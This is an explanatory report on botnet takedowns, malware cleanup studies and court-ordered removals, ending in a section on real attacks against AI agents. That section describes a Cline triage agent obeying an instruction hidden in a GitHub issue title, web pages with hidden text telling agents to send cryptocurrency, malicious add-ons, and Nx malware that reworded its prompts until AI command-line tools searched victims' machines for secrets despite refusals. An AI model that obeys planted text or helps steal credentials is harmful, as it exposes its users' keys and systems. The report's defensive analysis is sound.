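The operation against Sality targeted web domains as well as the botnet's network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, American agencies seized domains linked to Sality, and authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. Bots might otherwise have downloaded more malicious software from these sites while defenders were still isolating the infected machines.

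The operation against Sality isolated more than 15,000 machines, which were what was left of a much larger population. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Sality had infected more than 11 million machines over 23 years. Europol dates the police work to 2017. Authorities announced no arrests and have not publicly identified the operator, and it is unclear whether the operator will try to rebuild, according to *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026).

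Earlier operations had used the same general approach. GameOver Zeus, disrupted in 2014, used a peer-to-peer network and a list of generated domains, with the operator's servers behind both. CrowdStrike explains that defenders had to disrupt all three at once because the operator could have used any that remained to regain control.

Newer operators also use several channels at once. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet that targeted software developers and had four command channels. One relied on server addresses hidden in notes attached to transactions on Solana, a public blockchain, where neither a court nor a hosting company can simply delete them. Hijacked agents may pose a similar problem, since an outsider's instructions can reach them through ordinary email and web pages.

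### The operation of March 2026

Seizing servers and domain names is still the usual way to cut a botnet's command channel. On March 19, 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted at the same time against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad.

In the United States, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Defense Department inspector general's office, carried out warrants to seize US-registered domain names, virtual servers and other equipment, with help from the FBI's Anchorage office. Some of the alleged attacks had hit the Defense Department's network. The Conficker Working Group had depended on voluntary cooperation, but these agencies had a court's authority to seize what they needed, at least within the country.

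The Canadian and German actions also targeted the people who ran the botnets. Canada's national police worked with the provincial forces of Ontario and Quebec, and Germany's federal criminal police worked with cybercrime prosecutors in Cologne.

The U.S. Justice Department thanked 20 companies and other organizations for their help, but did not say what each one did:

- Akamai, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, DigitalOcean, Google, Lumen and Oracle, which run large networks or data centers
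- Epieos, the Shadowserver Foundation, SpyCloud, Synthient, Team Cymru, Unit 221B and XLAB, which investigate or track online threats
- Hydrolix, Nokia, Okta, PayPal, Registrar of Last Resort and Sony Interactive Entertainment

Court documents allege that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid more than 90,000, Kimwolf more than 25,000 and Mossad more than 1,000. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, and some received extortion demands.

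On May 20, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity, which had named him as a suspect in February.

The Justice Department said the March operation was meant to prevent further infections and limit future attacks. The only way to judge whether such an operation works is to compare the number of attacks before and after it.

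### What happened to paid attacks

The most thorough counts come from operations against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers instead of using bots, so the results may not hold for every botnet. But much of the trade in denial-of-service attacks goes through booters.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two rounds of domain seizures. In December 2022 police took the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they took the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

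The researchers worked with the police on the operation and hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could see who still tried to visit. They also used four sets of attack counts covering two years. Two came from decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, a third from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the last from the totals that booters advertise on their websites.

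Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, typically within a day. All 11 of those seized in May returned, typically within two days. The replacement sites were often almost identical to the originals but drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits.

Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent after the December seizures, and the effect lasted at most about six weeks. The May seizures had no clear effect. Smaller new booters accounted for the recovery. The two largest booters, which advertised more than half of all the attacks, survived both rounds of seizures.

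To separate the effect of the seizures from ordinary variation, Vu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for long-term trends and the time of year. A coefficient *b* in this model multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^b. The December coefficient for Hopscotch, one of the decoy networks, was −0.4991, which is a fall of 39 percent because e^(−0.4991) is about 0.61. The table converts the other coefficients the same way. UDP and TCP are two basic methods of sending internet traffic, and booters are known mostly for UDP attacks.

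| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks before and after the December 2022 seizures | Change estimated by the model | Estimated change at Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
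| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Part of the fall after the seizures may have been seasonal. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and the last column shows that in two of the sources, UDP attacks fell about as much a year earlier. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed, because all four sources showed a significant fall in 2022 and only two did in 2021. But they treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

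The finding of no effect in May is also uncertain. The AmpPot counts are consistent with anything from a 58 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, so they don't rule out a large effect. The booters' own totals give a narrower range, from a 9 percent fall to a 9 percent rise, which makes a large effect on the market as a whole unlikely.

### Emotet's return and Mozi's survivors

Emotet spread through email attachments and installed malicious software for other criminals. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of its servers, and in April they used that control to remove Emotet from infected computers. In November, the TrickBot botnet began installing a new version of Emotet, which was soon sending malicious email again. Emotet was able to return after losing its servers and bots because someone still had the code and a partner who could supply new victims.

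In late 2023 someone sent an update that shut down the malicious software on the bots of Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. Mozi survived, although many people described the result as a complete takedown. Nobody has established who sent the update, though suspicion has fallen on Mozi's creators and on the Chinese authorities.

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of about 12,500 Mozi-infected hosts a day over ten months of monitoring in 2025. Earlier studies, using somewhat different methods, found roughly 10,000 to 20,000 a day in 2019 and 17,000 in 2022. The new count could be too low, because several devices can share one internet address and the researchers may not have been able to see some bots.

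Nobody seems to be running the botnet. The researchers found no new versions of its software and no new instructions, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. The two most common sets of instructions still tell bots to report to a website that appears to be offline.

Mozi lasts because each bot stores a copy of the malicious software and passes it on without a server. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, so the botnet survives mainly by reinfecting devices, though it can also infect new ones. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014, perhaps because old, vulnerable devices had come online there.

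A small number of long-lived bots help hold the network together. Only 83 were active throughout the period when the researchers collected the bots' lists, but 71 percent of the other bots had listed at least one of them. Removing them might damage the network considerably. Mohammed and colleagues warn that until somebody does, Mozi's creators could come back and use it again.

### Whether takedowns are worth the effort

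The fall in booter attacks after the December 2022 seizures was small when measured over a year, which is one argument that takedowns are futile. If attacks fell by 30 percent for six full weeks, the seizures prevented about as many as would normally occur in 1.8 weeks, or 3.5 percent of a year's total. Keeping attacks 30 percent lower all year would take about nine equally effective operations.

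Operators also learn from takedowns. Conficker's list of domain names grew from 250 to 50,000 within weeks of the defenders' first success. An operator who isn't arrested can also build another botnet. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* links the Russian spammer Pyotr Levashov to three successive botnets, Storm, Waledac and Kelihos. Kelihos was still running when police arrested him in 2017.

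Vu and colleagues accept that the effects are short-lived but reject the conclusion. In *Taking Down Booters*, a post about the study on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, they argue that repeated disruption wastes operators' time and makes customers wonder whether the next site belongs to the police. Nearly half of the booters seized in December never returned, and some of their operators advertised their code for sale or looked for ordinary programming work. On one large hacking forum, people had largely stopped describing booters as legal. The researchers would count it as a win if teenagers no longer bought booter services casually, even if committed criminals carried on.

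This reply is convincing about the casual operators but weaker about the committed ones, since all nine booters that police seized a second time came back. However, the May operation was less than a quarter the size of December's, so it was hardly a fair test of sustained pressure.

Like domain seizures, advertising can discourage attacks. Vu and colleagues cite an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning potential customers that these attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

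How much time a seizure gains depends largely on how quickly the botnet's operator can replace the lost bots. Sality had gathered its remaining machines over 23 years of slow spreading, so its operator would probably need a long time to rebuild. Kimwolf had regrown within days after an earlier attempt to cut off its servers, so a seizure alone gains little time against a botnet like it.

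## How infected machines were cleaned

More than five years after defenders cut Conficker's operator off from most of the botnet, nearly a million computers still had the worm. The Conficker Working Group listed clean-up as its biggest failure.

An abandoned infection still matters because a computer vulnerable to one piece of malware is often vulnerable to others. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious threat. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records. A day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6 percent, which is still large given that each botnet had infected only a small share of broadband customers.

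### Almost six years of Conficker

Several countries set up national centers to help people clean their computers. Germany's, called Botfrei, opened in 2010. It identified infected computers, had internet providers alert the affected customers, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar programs.

Asghari and colleagues tested whether these centers sped up clean-up, using sinkhole records of Conficker infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker suited the test because its operator had abandoned it and the patch had long been available, so changes in the number of bots mostly reflected clean-up.

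The researchers first had to make the countries comparable. A German customer's internet address typically changed every day, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months, so a weekly count of addresses would have made Germany look far worse than it was. They instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour. This misses computers that are switched off, but that matters little when comparing how fast each country's total is shrinking. They also discarded sudden drops, most of which occurred because a sinkhole had stopped working, and divided each total by the country's number of broadband subscribers.

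In every country the number of bots rose along an S-shaped curve, peaked around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the fall with this equation:

bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − P))

Here *H* is the number of bots at the peak, *P* is the week of the peak, and *γ* is the weekly clean-up rate. The median country had a *γ* of 0.009, so it lost about 0.9 percent of its remaining bots each week. Over a year that comes to 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent. At this rate a country takes about a year and a half to halve its infections and almost five years to remove 90 percent of them. The slowest countries lost about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50 percent.

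Countries with national centers were scattered throughout this range. The difference between their clean-up rates and other countries' was not statistically significant, as chance alone would produce one at least as large more than half the time (p = 0.54).

This evidence against the centers is limited, because so few countries had one that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Botfrei's staff also said much of Germany's response to Conficker came before the center opened. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they sent Conficker data to internet providers, but the providers may have ignored it because nobody controlled the botnet anymore. Asghari and colleagues consider that a failure too, since the centers existed to get providers and their customers to act.

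Differences in unlicensed software use and in the development of computing and internet access explained 78 percent of the variation in the outbreak's peak between countries, after the researchers adjusted for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of unlicensed software as in countries with low rates. They were 2.2 times as high in countries with poorly developed computing and internet access as in well-developed ones. Unlicensed software probably matters because its users often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy.

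These characteristics explain the size of the peak, but the speed of clean-up remained largely unexplained. It was only weakly related to how quickly people bought new computers. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the vulnerable versions of Windows, so people with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace them. The worm also turned off Windows updates and blocked security websites, which kept automatic removal tools from reaching infected computers. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others were soon infected again.

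### Quarantine by an internet provider

Unlike a national center, an internet provider can quarantine customers with infected devices. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues tested quarantine on customers whose devices had Mirai. More than 87 percent of the Mirai-infected addresses they observed worldwide belonged to consumer broadband providers, which know which customer has each address.

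The researchers' partner was a European internet provider with several million customers. When a quarantined customer tried to browse the web, a page appeared that described the infection and how to remove it. Only 41 approved websites still worked, including banking, webmail and clean-up tools. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done to fix the problem, but the provider had no way to check their answers. Those who kept returning to quarantine lost this option and had to ask staff for help. The provider released anyone still in quarantine after 30 days.

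Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, to an email with the same advice, or to no notice for 14 days. They also followed 97 customers the provider had quarantined earlier that year, using an older version of the notice. For comparison, they tracked infections on the provider's business network and at its budget brand, where nobody received a notice.

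| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine (randomized) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomized) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomized) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Quarantine with older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

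A quarantined device cannot attack anyone, so it would look clean from outside even if it was still infected. The researchers therefore watched for another 21 days and counted a customer as still infected if any sign of Mirai reappeared.

Of the quarantined users, 92 percent recovered, compared with 74 percent of those who received no notice. Most of the quarantined users would therefore have recovered anyway, and the measured gain from quarantine was 18 percentage points. Because the groups were small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Quarantine also shortened the typical infection by more than half, so infected machines spent less time attacking other people.

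In the first trial, email did no better than no notice, but the trial was too small to rule out a benefit of up to 20 percentage points. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran a second randomized trial with 177 customers in the Netherlands. Among those who answered a survey, 90 percent of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 51 percent of those who received no notice. Eight of the 11 surveyed customers in the email group were clean, but a broken mail server had kept that group very small, so the second trial also leaves open whether email helps.

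### Why so many devices recovered on their own

Since a restart removes Mirai, many devices may have recovered because someone turned them off. More than a third of infections in the group that received no notice disappeared within an hour, after only one or two sightings. Businesses probably restart their equipment less often than households, which would explain why their infections lasted longer.

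A restarted device still has its factory password, though. Çetin and colleagues tested how soon Mirai would return on seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory. After a restart, all but one were infected again, on average within an hour. The router was reinfected in less than two minutes. The exception, a camera, refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

The customers' devices did far better. Of the 97 customers quarantined before the trial, only five showed signs of Mirai again during five months of monitoring. Some had taken steps that worked. More than a third of the interviewed customers who had read a notice had disconnected a device, and one said he had thrown it away. Others had reset their routers, which on some models closes the openings Mirai used.

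But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. They can't have been following the provider's advice, and a restart alone would not have protected them for that long. Çetin and colleagues say they have no satisfactory explanation, so it is unclear how much quarantine contributed to the low rate of reinfection.

### Malware that survives a restart

Some newer malware writes itself into a device's permanent storage. QSnatch, which infects network storage drives made by QNAP, also blocks updates and steals passwords. QNAP's advice for removing it listed 84 actions.

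*Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) followed 760 customers of a Dutch provider, most of whom received their notices by email. The average QSnatch infection lasted 108 days, compared with 36 for Windows malware and 19 for Mirai. After 180 days, about 30 percent of the QSnatch infections and none of the Mirai infections remained.

Email notices clearly helped with QSnatch. The provider was changing its computer systems during the study, so some notices went out weeks or months late, more or less at random. None of the 51 interviewed customers whose notice dates were known removed QSnatch before receiving a notice. Almost half removed it within two days of the first notice, including nine whose drives had been infected for one to eight months. The others needed reminders, and six customers received 11 or more. One man ignored the first emails because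 he doubted that they came from his provider.

These customers were unusually capable, as more than half of those interviewed worked in information technology. Most also used a shorter list of nine steps that the provider had written for them. An ordinary household with a persistent infection in its television box would probably do worse.

The contrast with Mirai suggests that warnings matter most when an infection doesn't go away by itself. A harmful instruction saved in an AI agent's memory would likewise survive a restart, so Mirai's recovery rates are a poor guide to how quickly hijacked agents would recover.

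### What happens when customers follow the advice

An internet provider can see that some device in a home is infected but usually can't tell which one, so its advice has to cover everything from cameras to printers. The Dutch provider asked customers with Mirai infections to find the devices that might be infected, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router and change the router's password.

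In *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (2021), Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues listened by phone as 17 customers tried to follow the cleanup steps at home. Only four completed them all. Three changed the password on the suspected device, four others thought it had no password, and four didn't know how to change it. One man couldn't look up his camera's manufacturer because the camera had no brand name. Nine people unplugged the router and plugged it back in instead of resetting it to factory settings.

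Fourteen of the 17 were nonetheless clean after four days, though Mirai returned to three of those homes within the next two weeks. Customers couldn't tell from their devices whether they had succeeded, and some kept asking the researcher whether the virus was gone.

Customers in the larger Dutch trial showed the same mixture of effort and confusion. Of the 50 notified customers surveyed, 92 percent took at least one recommended step, but only 24 percent took all five. Rodríguez and colleagues estimated that taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32 percent, while signs of a competing infection in the home lowered it by 54 percent. Many customers found their own solution, such as updating the software or no longer using the device.

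*Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Japanese website where people can have their home connection scanned for infected or vulnerable devices. It served 114,747 people in 27 months and found infections in the homes of 171. Of those, 67 came back for another check, and 59 of them (88 percent) had improved. Improvement was therefore confirmed for only about a third of all infected users. People who choose to visit such a site are also likely to be more careful than average.

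Providers can also block the types of connection that malicious software uses to spread. Noroozian, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, studied 342 broadband providers in 83 countries over more than four years. Blocking these connections had no significant effect on the number of Mirai infections. Providers that did better at cleaning up other malicious software and fixing badly configured servers had significantly fewer Mirai infections. Their good general practice may have reduced infections, or they may differ in other ways, such as having customers with newer equipment.

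Quarantine has the best evidence behind it, but few providers use it. The provider pays for the staff and the phone calls, while most of the benefit goes to people outside its network. About half of the quarantined customers in the study by Çetin and colleagues called the help desk. Of the 97 customers who received the older notice, 18 complained that they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. A company that could suspend a customer's hijacked agent would have a similar reason to hesitate.

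### Removal under a court order

Police can sometimes remove malicious software without waiting for the machine's owner to act. Once they control the servers that the bots contact, they can command the bots to stop running or delete themselves. This practice began cautiously in the United States with the Coreflood botnet in 2011.

The Coreflood malware stole passwords and banking details, and had infected more than 2 million computers. In April 2011, a federal court in Connecticut issued warrants to seize its control servers and domain names. A separate civil order let the government run replacement servers and answer bots in the United States with a stop command already built into the malware. Coreflood restarted whenever the computer did, so the servers had to keep repeating the command. The order did not allow officials to look at the owners' files. Signals from American bots fell by about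 90 percent in under two weeks. The FBI later deleted Coreflood from about 19,000 computers, and did so only with the owners' written consent.

Ordinary search warrants were awkward for this work because Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let a magistrate judge authorize searches only within the judge's own district, and a botnet's victims may live in all 94 federal districts. Since December 1, 2016, the rule has let one judge authorize remote searches in many districts at once if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location, or if a hacking investigation involves damaged computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but can do so after the search.

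European police removed Emotet in 2021 by replacing the malware on the seized servers with a file made by Germany's federal police. Infected computers around the world downloaded the file as a routine update. It cut them off from Emotet's operators and, on April 25, deleted Emotet. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

In August 2023 the FBI took over the command channel of QakBot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, about 200,000 of them in the United States. With court authorization, it redirected the bots to its own servers and had them download a program that uninstalled QakBot. The Justice Department said the FBI did not read or change the owners' information and left any other malware in place.

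PlugX was a spying tool that hackers working for the Chinese government had used for years. Sekoia, a French security company, gained control of a server that one version of PlugX contacted and found that the malware would delete itself on command. Starting in August 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants that allowed the FBI to send this command to infected computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired in January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks.

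The most recent case is Gootloader, malware that gave criminals access to computers they could then hold for ransom. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (November 12, 2026) announced that officials with court authorization had removed the malware from more than 100 servers, some of them ordinary WordPress websites that criminals had broken into. Officials also seized the American domain names used to deliver and control Gootloader.

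Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, so the servers were a small share of the affected machines. But criminals had infected the computers through compromised websites, so cleaning a website protects its future visitors. For the computers already infected, the Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and national response teams to identify and notify victims and help them clean up. The court-ordered removal supplemented this slower work.

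### The case against removal without permission

The owners of these computers are victims, and in most of the operations nobody asked them before changing what was on their machines. When the change to Rule 41 was pending, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon objected that a single warrant could let the government hack a huge number of computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. He tried to block the change in the Senate and failed.

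The Justice Department answered that the change affected only which judge could hear a request. It said investigators would still have to show probable cause, and that without the change they would have to apply to dozens of courts for the same operation. Waiting for owners to act also leaves infected machines able to harm other people. Owners of computers infected with Conficker had years to clean them, and many never did. Consent worked for Coreflood partly because the FBI could identify some large organizations with many infected computers. Getting signatures from hundreds of thousands of households would be much harder.

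These replies make a good case for acting without consent when the infection is dangerous and the owner is hard to reach, but they don't justify leaving the owner uninformed afterward. Someone whose computer had QakBot may have had passwords stolen and may have other malware, and can't deal with either without knowing about the infection.

The legal basis is also not fully settled, despite the number of operations. Rule 41 allows officers to search computers and to seize or copy information, but it doesn't mention deleting software. Judges have still granted prosecutors search and seizure warrants to delete malware. Owners seldom have a reason to challenge a warrant that was used to remove malware from their computers, so higher courts have had little occasion to examine the practice.

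Cleanup commands could also damage the computers they run on. In 2011 Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the Coreflood plan "extremely sketchy" because nobody could be sure what a command would do on every stranger's computer. An infected machine might be running hospital equipment. Officials have tried to limit this risk by using commands that the malware already accepts and by testing them first. The FBI said its tests of the PlugX command showed no effect on the computers' legitimate functions. No widespread damage has come to light from any of these operations, but the agencies that ran them are the main source of information about the results.

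Jurisdiction is the hardest problem, because an American judge has no general power to authorize changes to a computer in another country. The Coreflood order and the PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States. In the Emotet and QakBot cleanups, the removal files also went to computers in countries whose courts had not approved them. Supporters can point out that the bots were already fetching files from those servers and that leaving foreign victims infected would have helped nobody. But a government that accepts this argument from an ally may not want to accept it from a rival.

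For PlugX, Sekoia offered each country's authorities a list of infected addresses on their networks and let them decide whether to have the deletion command sent there. This respects national law, but it leaves machines infected wherever the authorities don't respond. The command also couldn't reach every copy, because this version of PlugX spread through USB drives too, and an infected drive that is unplugged when the command is sent can still infect a clean computer later.

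## How agents have been hijacked so far

As of December 6, 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a botnet made of users' own agents. The known incidents are smaller or of a different kind. Attackers have planted text for agents to read, published malicious add-ons, used AI systems that their owners left open to the internet, and stolen credentials from a company that stored them for its users. Often they wanted the credentials or the computer and had little interest in controlling the agent.

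The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such a botnet would be hard to build. Large companies began offering consumers agents with access to their mailboxes only in 2026, so attackers have had little time to target them. Several of the best-documented incidents involve software developers, who started using agents earlier and whose computers hold valuable credentials. Ordinary users may also be slower to recognize and report a hijacking.

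### Text planted for agents to read

The clearest case of harm from prompt injection involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers used another AI agent, powered by Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports posted on the project's GitHub page. An unknown person put an instruction in the title of one report, and the sorting agent carried it out. Together with a weakness in the project's build system, this reportedly gave the attacker a credential for publishing new versions of Cline (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*).

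On February 17, 2026, the attacker used the credential to release an unauthorized version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw without the user's consent. This version had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The title overstates what the number shows, because one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* mentions that Microsoft noticed a rise in new copies of OpenClaw, so some of the installations succeeded.

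These machines were not a botnet, because Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious, and installing it doesn't by itself let an outsider control it. But the attacker needed to mislead only one agent, once, to change the software on many people's computers. Hijacking the sorting agent was dangerous because it was part of the process that produced Cline, and the people affected had never used that agent.

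Other records give the number of attempts but not how many worked. An assessment of the first 72 hours of Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, found 506 prompt injection attacks, some meant to make agents upvote posts or follow accounts. Tran reports that a single person or group was responsible for most of the injections researchers saw there. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers or victims there were.

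*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes how, by August, criminals were developing tools for attacks of this general kind. Neither development shows that any agent paid. Keeping text on a web page costs almost nothing, so an attacker might keep trying even if nearly every agent ignored it.

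Researchers have had more visible success than criminals. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams showed four ways of breaking AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and one of the attacks tampered with an agent's memory. These demonstrations show that the weaknesses are real, but there seems to be no public count of how often ordinary users' agents face such attacks.

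### Malicious add-ons and packages

Add-ons have been a steadier problem. By February 2026, researchers had found malware in hundreds of add-ons for OpenClaw, including some that stole cryptocurrency wallet keys and passwords saved in the browser. In June, researchers found more, including two that stole information from Macs (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*). In November, the security company Acronis put its own count at more than 575 malicious add-ons (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*).

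These counts may overlap, so adding them together could count some packages twice. They also measure packages rather than victims, and a single add-on could have reached thousands of people or none.

The add-ons Acronis counted were disguised as useful tools and installed programs that steal information, mine cryptocurrency or give an outsider access to the computer. Once this malware is running, it doesn't need an agent, and deleting the add-on would not necessarily remove it. For many victims, OpenClaw's marketplace may have been just a new source of familiar malware. Other add-ons could work through the agent itself, because an add-on can contain instructions as well as code and can use the permissions the user has given the agent. It isn't clear from Acronis's total alone how common each type was.

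An attack in August 2025 combined ordinary malware with AI tools that the victims already used. On August 26, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool distributed through npm, a public registry of code packages. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the malware collected cryptocurrency wallets, GitHub and npm tokens, and other keys from developers' machines. If the malware found AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, it also used them to look for files likely to contain secrets.

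The tools did not respond consistently. The attackers released at least four versions of their request to get around refusals and improve the results, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025). Paul McCarty, a researcher who analyzed the malware, found in his own tests that the tools sometimes ignored their safety rules. An attacker who reaches many machines can tolerate refusals on some of them, unlike someone trying to hijack one particular person's agent.

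The malware copied what it found into new public repositories in the victims' own GitHub accounts. The number of these repositories suggests that the first wave hit about 1,400 developers, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI Tools to compromise NX developer package*. GitHub disabled the repositories on August 27, but some of the stolen tokens still worked. The next day the attackers used them to make victims' private repositories public, as GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) describes. This second wave exposed more than 5,500 repositories belonging to over 400 users and organizations.

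Many victims also had a sign that something was wrong, which the owner of an infected camera rarely gets. The malware changed settings so that the computer tried to shut down whenever the user opened a command window. Developers who looked into the crashes helped expose the attack.

It is unclear how much the AI tools added, because the malware was already running on the developer's machine and could have searched the files without them. The Nx attack is good evidence that attackers will use an agent if they find one, but it doesn't show that they needed it. The tools were also hijacked only briefly, for a single job, and the lasting damage came from the stolen tokens.

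### Systems left open to the internet

Some people run AI models on servers that anyone can reach, which makes the models easy to find and use, just as factory logins made cameras easy for Mirai to take over. The security company Sysdig reports that researchers have catalogued about 175,000 exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, in more than 130 countries. An exposed model is usually less dangerous than an exposed agent because it may have no access to anyone's mail or files, in which case an intruder gains only free use of the model.

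Attackers have found free use of exposed models valuable. On June 12, 2026, Sysdig observed someone using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Later that summer, the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of an agent designed to work in the same way. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their instructions, believing it was a real model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported the discovery on October 21.

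The agent was meant to search for new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It had about 74 tools, including some for managing a botnet. The owner of the exposed model would pay for this work, and the attackers would stay anonymous.

Symantec's decoy never carried out the instructions, so the capture shows only what the operators intended. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses over the monitoring period. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), most of these came from people or programs looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys, or checking for files that might contain passwords. The number shows that an open server will quickly attract visitors, but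 it doesn't measure this one agent's activity.

The agent Symantec described belonged to the attackers from the start, although news reports described it as hijacked. The attackers took over the model it used. This matters for the response because a model provider can normally close an abusive customer's account, but when the model runs on someone else's server, only the server's owner can switch it off, and the owner may not know that anyone else is using it.

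Sekoia, the French security company that helped remove PlugX, observed a case closer to hijacking a user's agent. It ran a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building AI agents. An intruder stole credentials from the server and tried to misuse the agent on it. As with Symantec's decoy, there was no real victim, so the case shows that attackers are interested in such agents, but not how many they have reached.

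### Carelessly stored credentials

Moltbook had the largest publicly reported exposure of agent accounts. In early 2026, researchers from Wiz found that they could read the site's database, which contained about 1.5 million tokens for agent accounts belonging to some 17,000 people. Anyone with a token could edit or delete that agent's posts and publish new ones in its name, including harmful instructions for other agents. The database also exposed private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses. That is about twice the number of people thought to be behind the accounts, so the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

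Moltbook has since fixed the vulnerability, and there are no reports that criminals took the tokens before then. The exposure was also less serious than the figure of 1.5 million suggests, because the tokens controlled accounts on Moltbook and didn't give access to their owners' mailboxes. To reach the mailboxes, an attacker would still have had to mislead the agents through what they read on the site, and some agents had no access to mail.

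In October 2026, a breach at the company behind OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, cost some users money. Some OpenCode users keep their API keys, which let software use a paid AI model, on a website called OpenCode Console. On October 17 the company announced that attackers had broken into an older system overnight and affected 1.4 percent of Console users, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026). Developers began reporting charges they had not authorized. Some lost hundreds of dollars, and a few reported totals above $1,000, according to Сизов (2026), in *Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode*.

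The keys were stolen without any agent misbehaving. OpenCode's co-founder said the breach did not affect the agent that runs on users' own machines, because the keys it uses never reach the company. The stolen keys worked without an agent, so users who had switched theirs off would still have been charged. Some users noticed the theft only because they had set up spending alerts.

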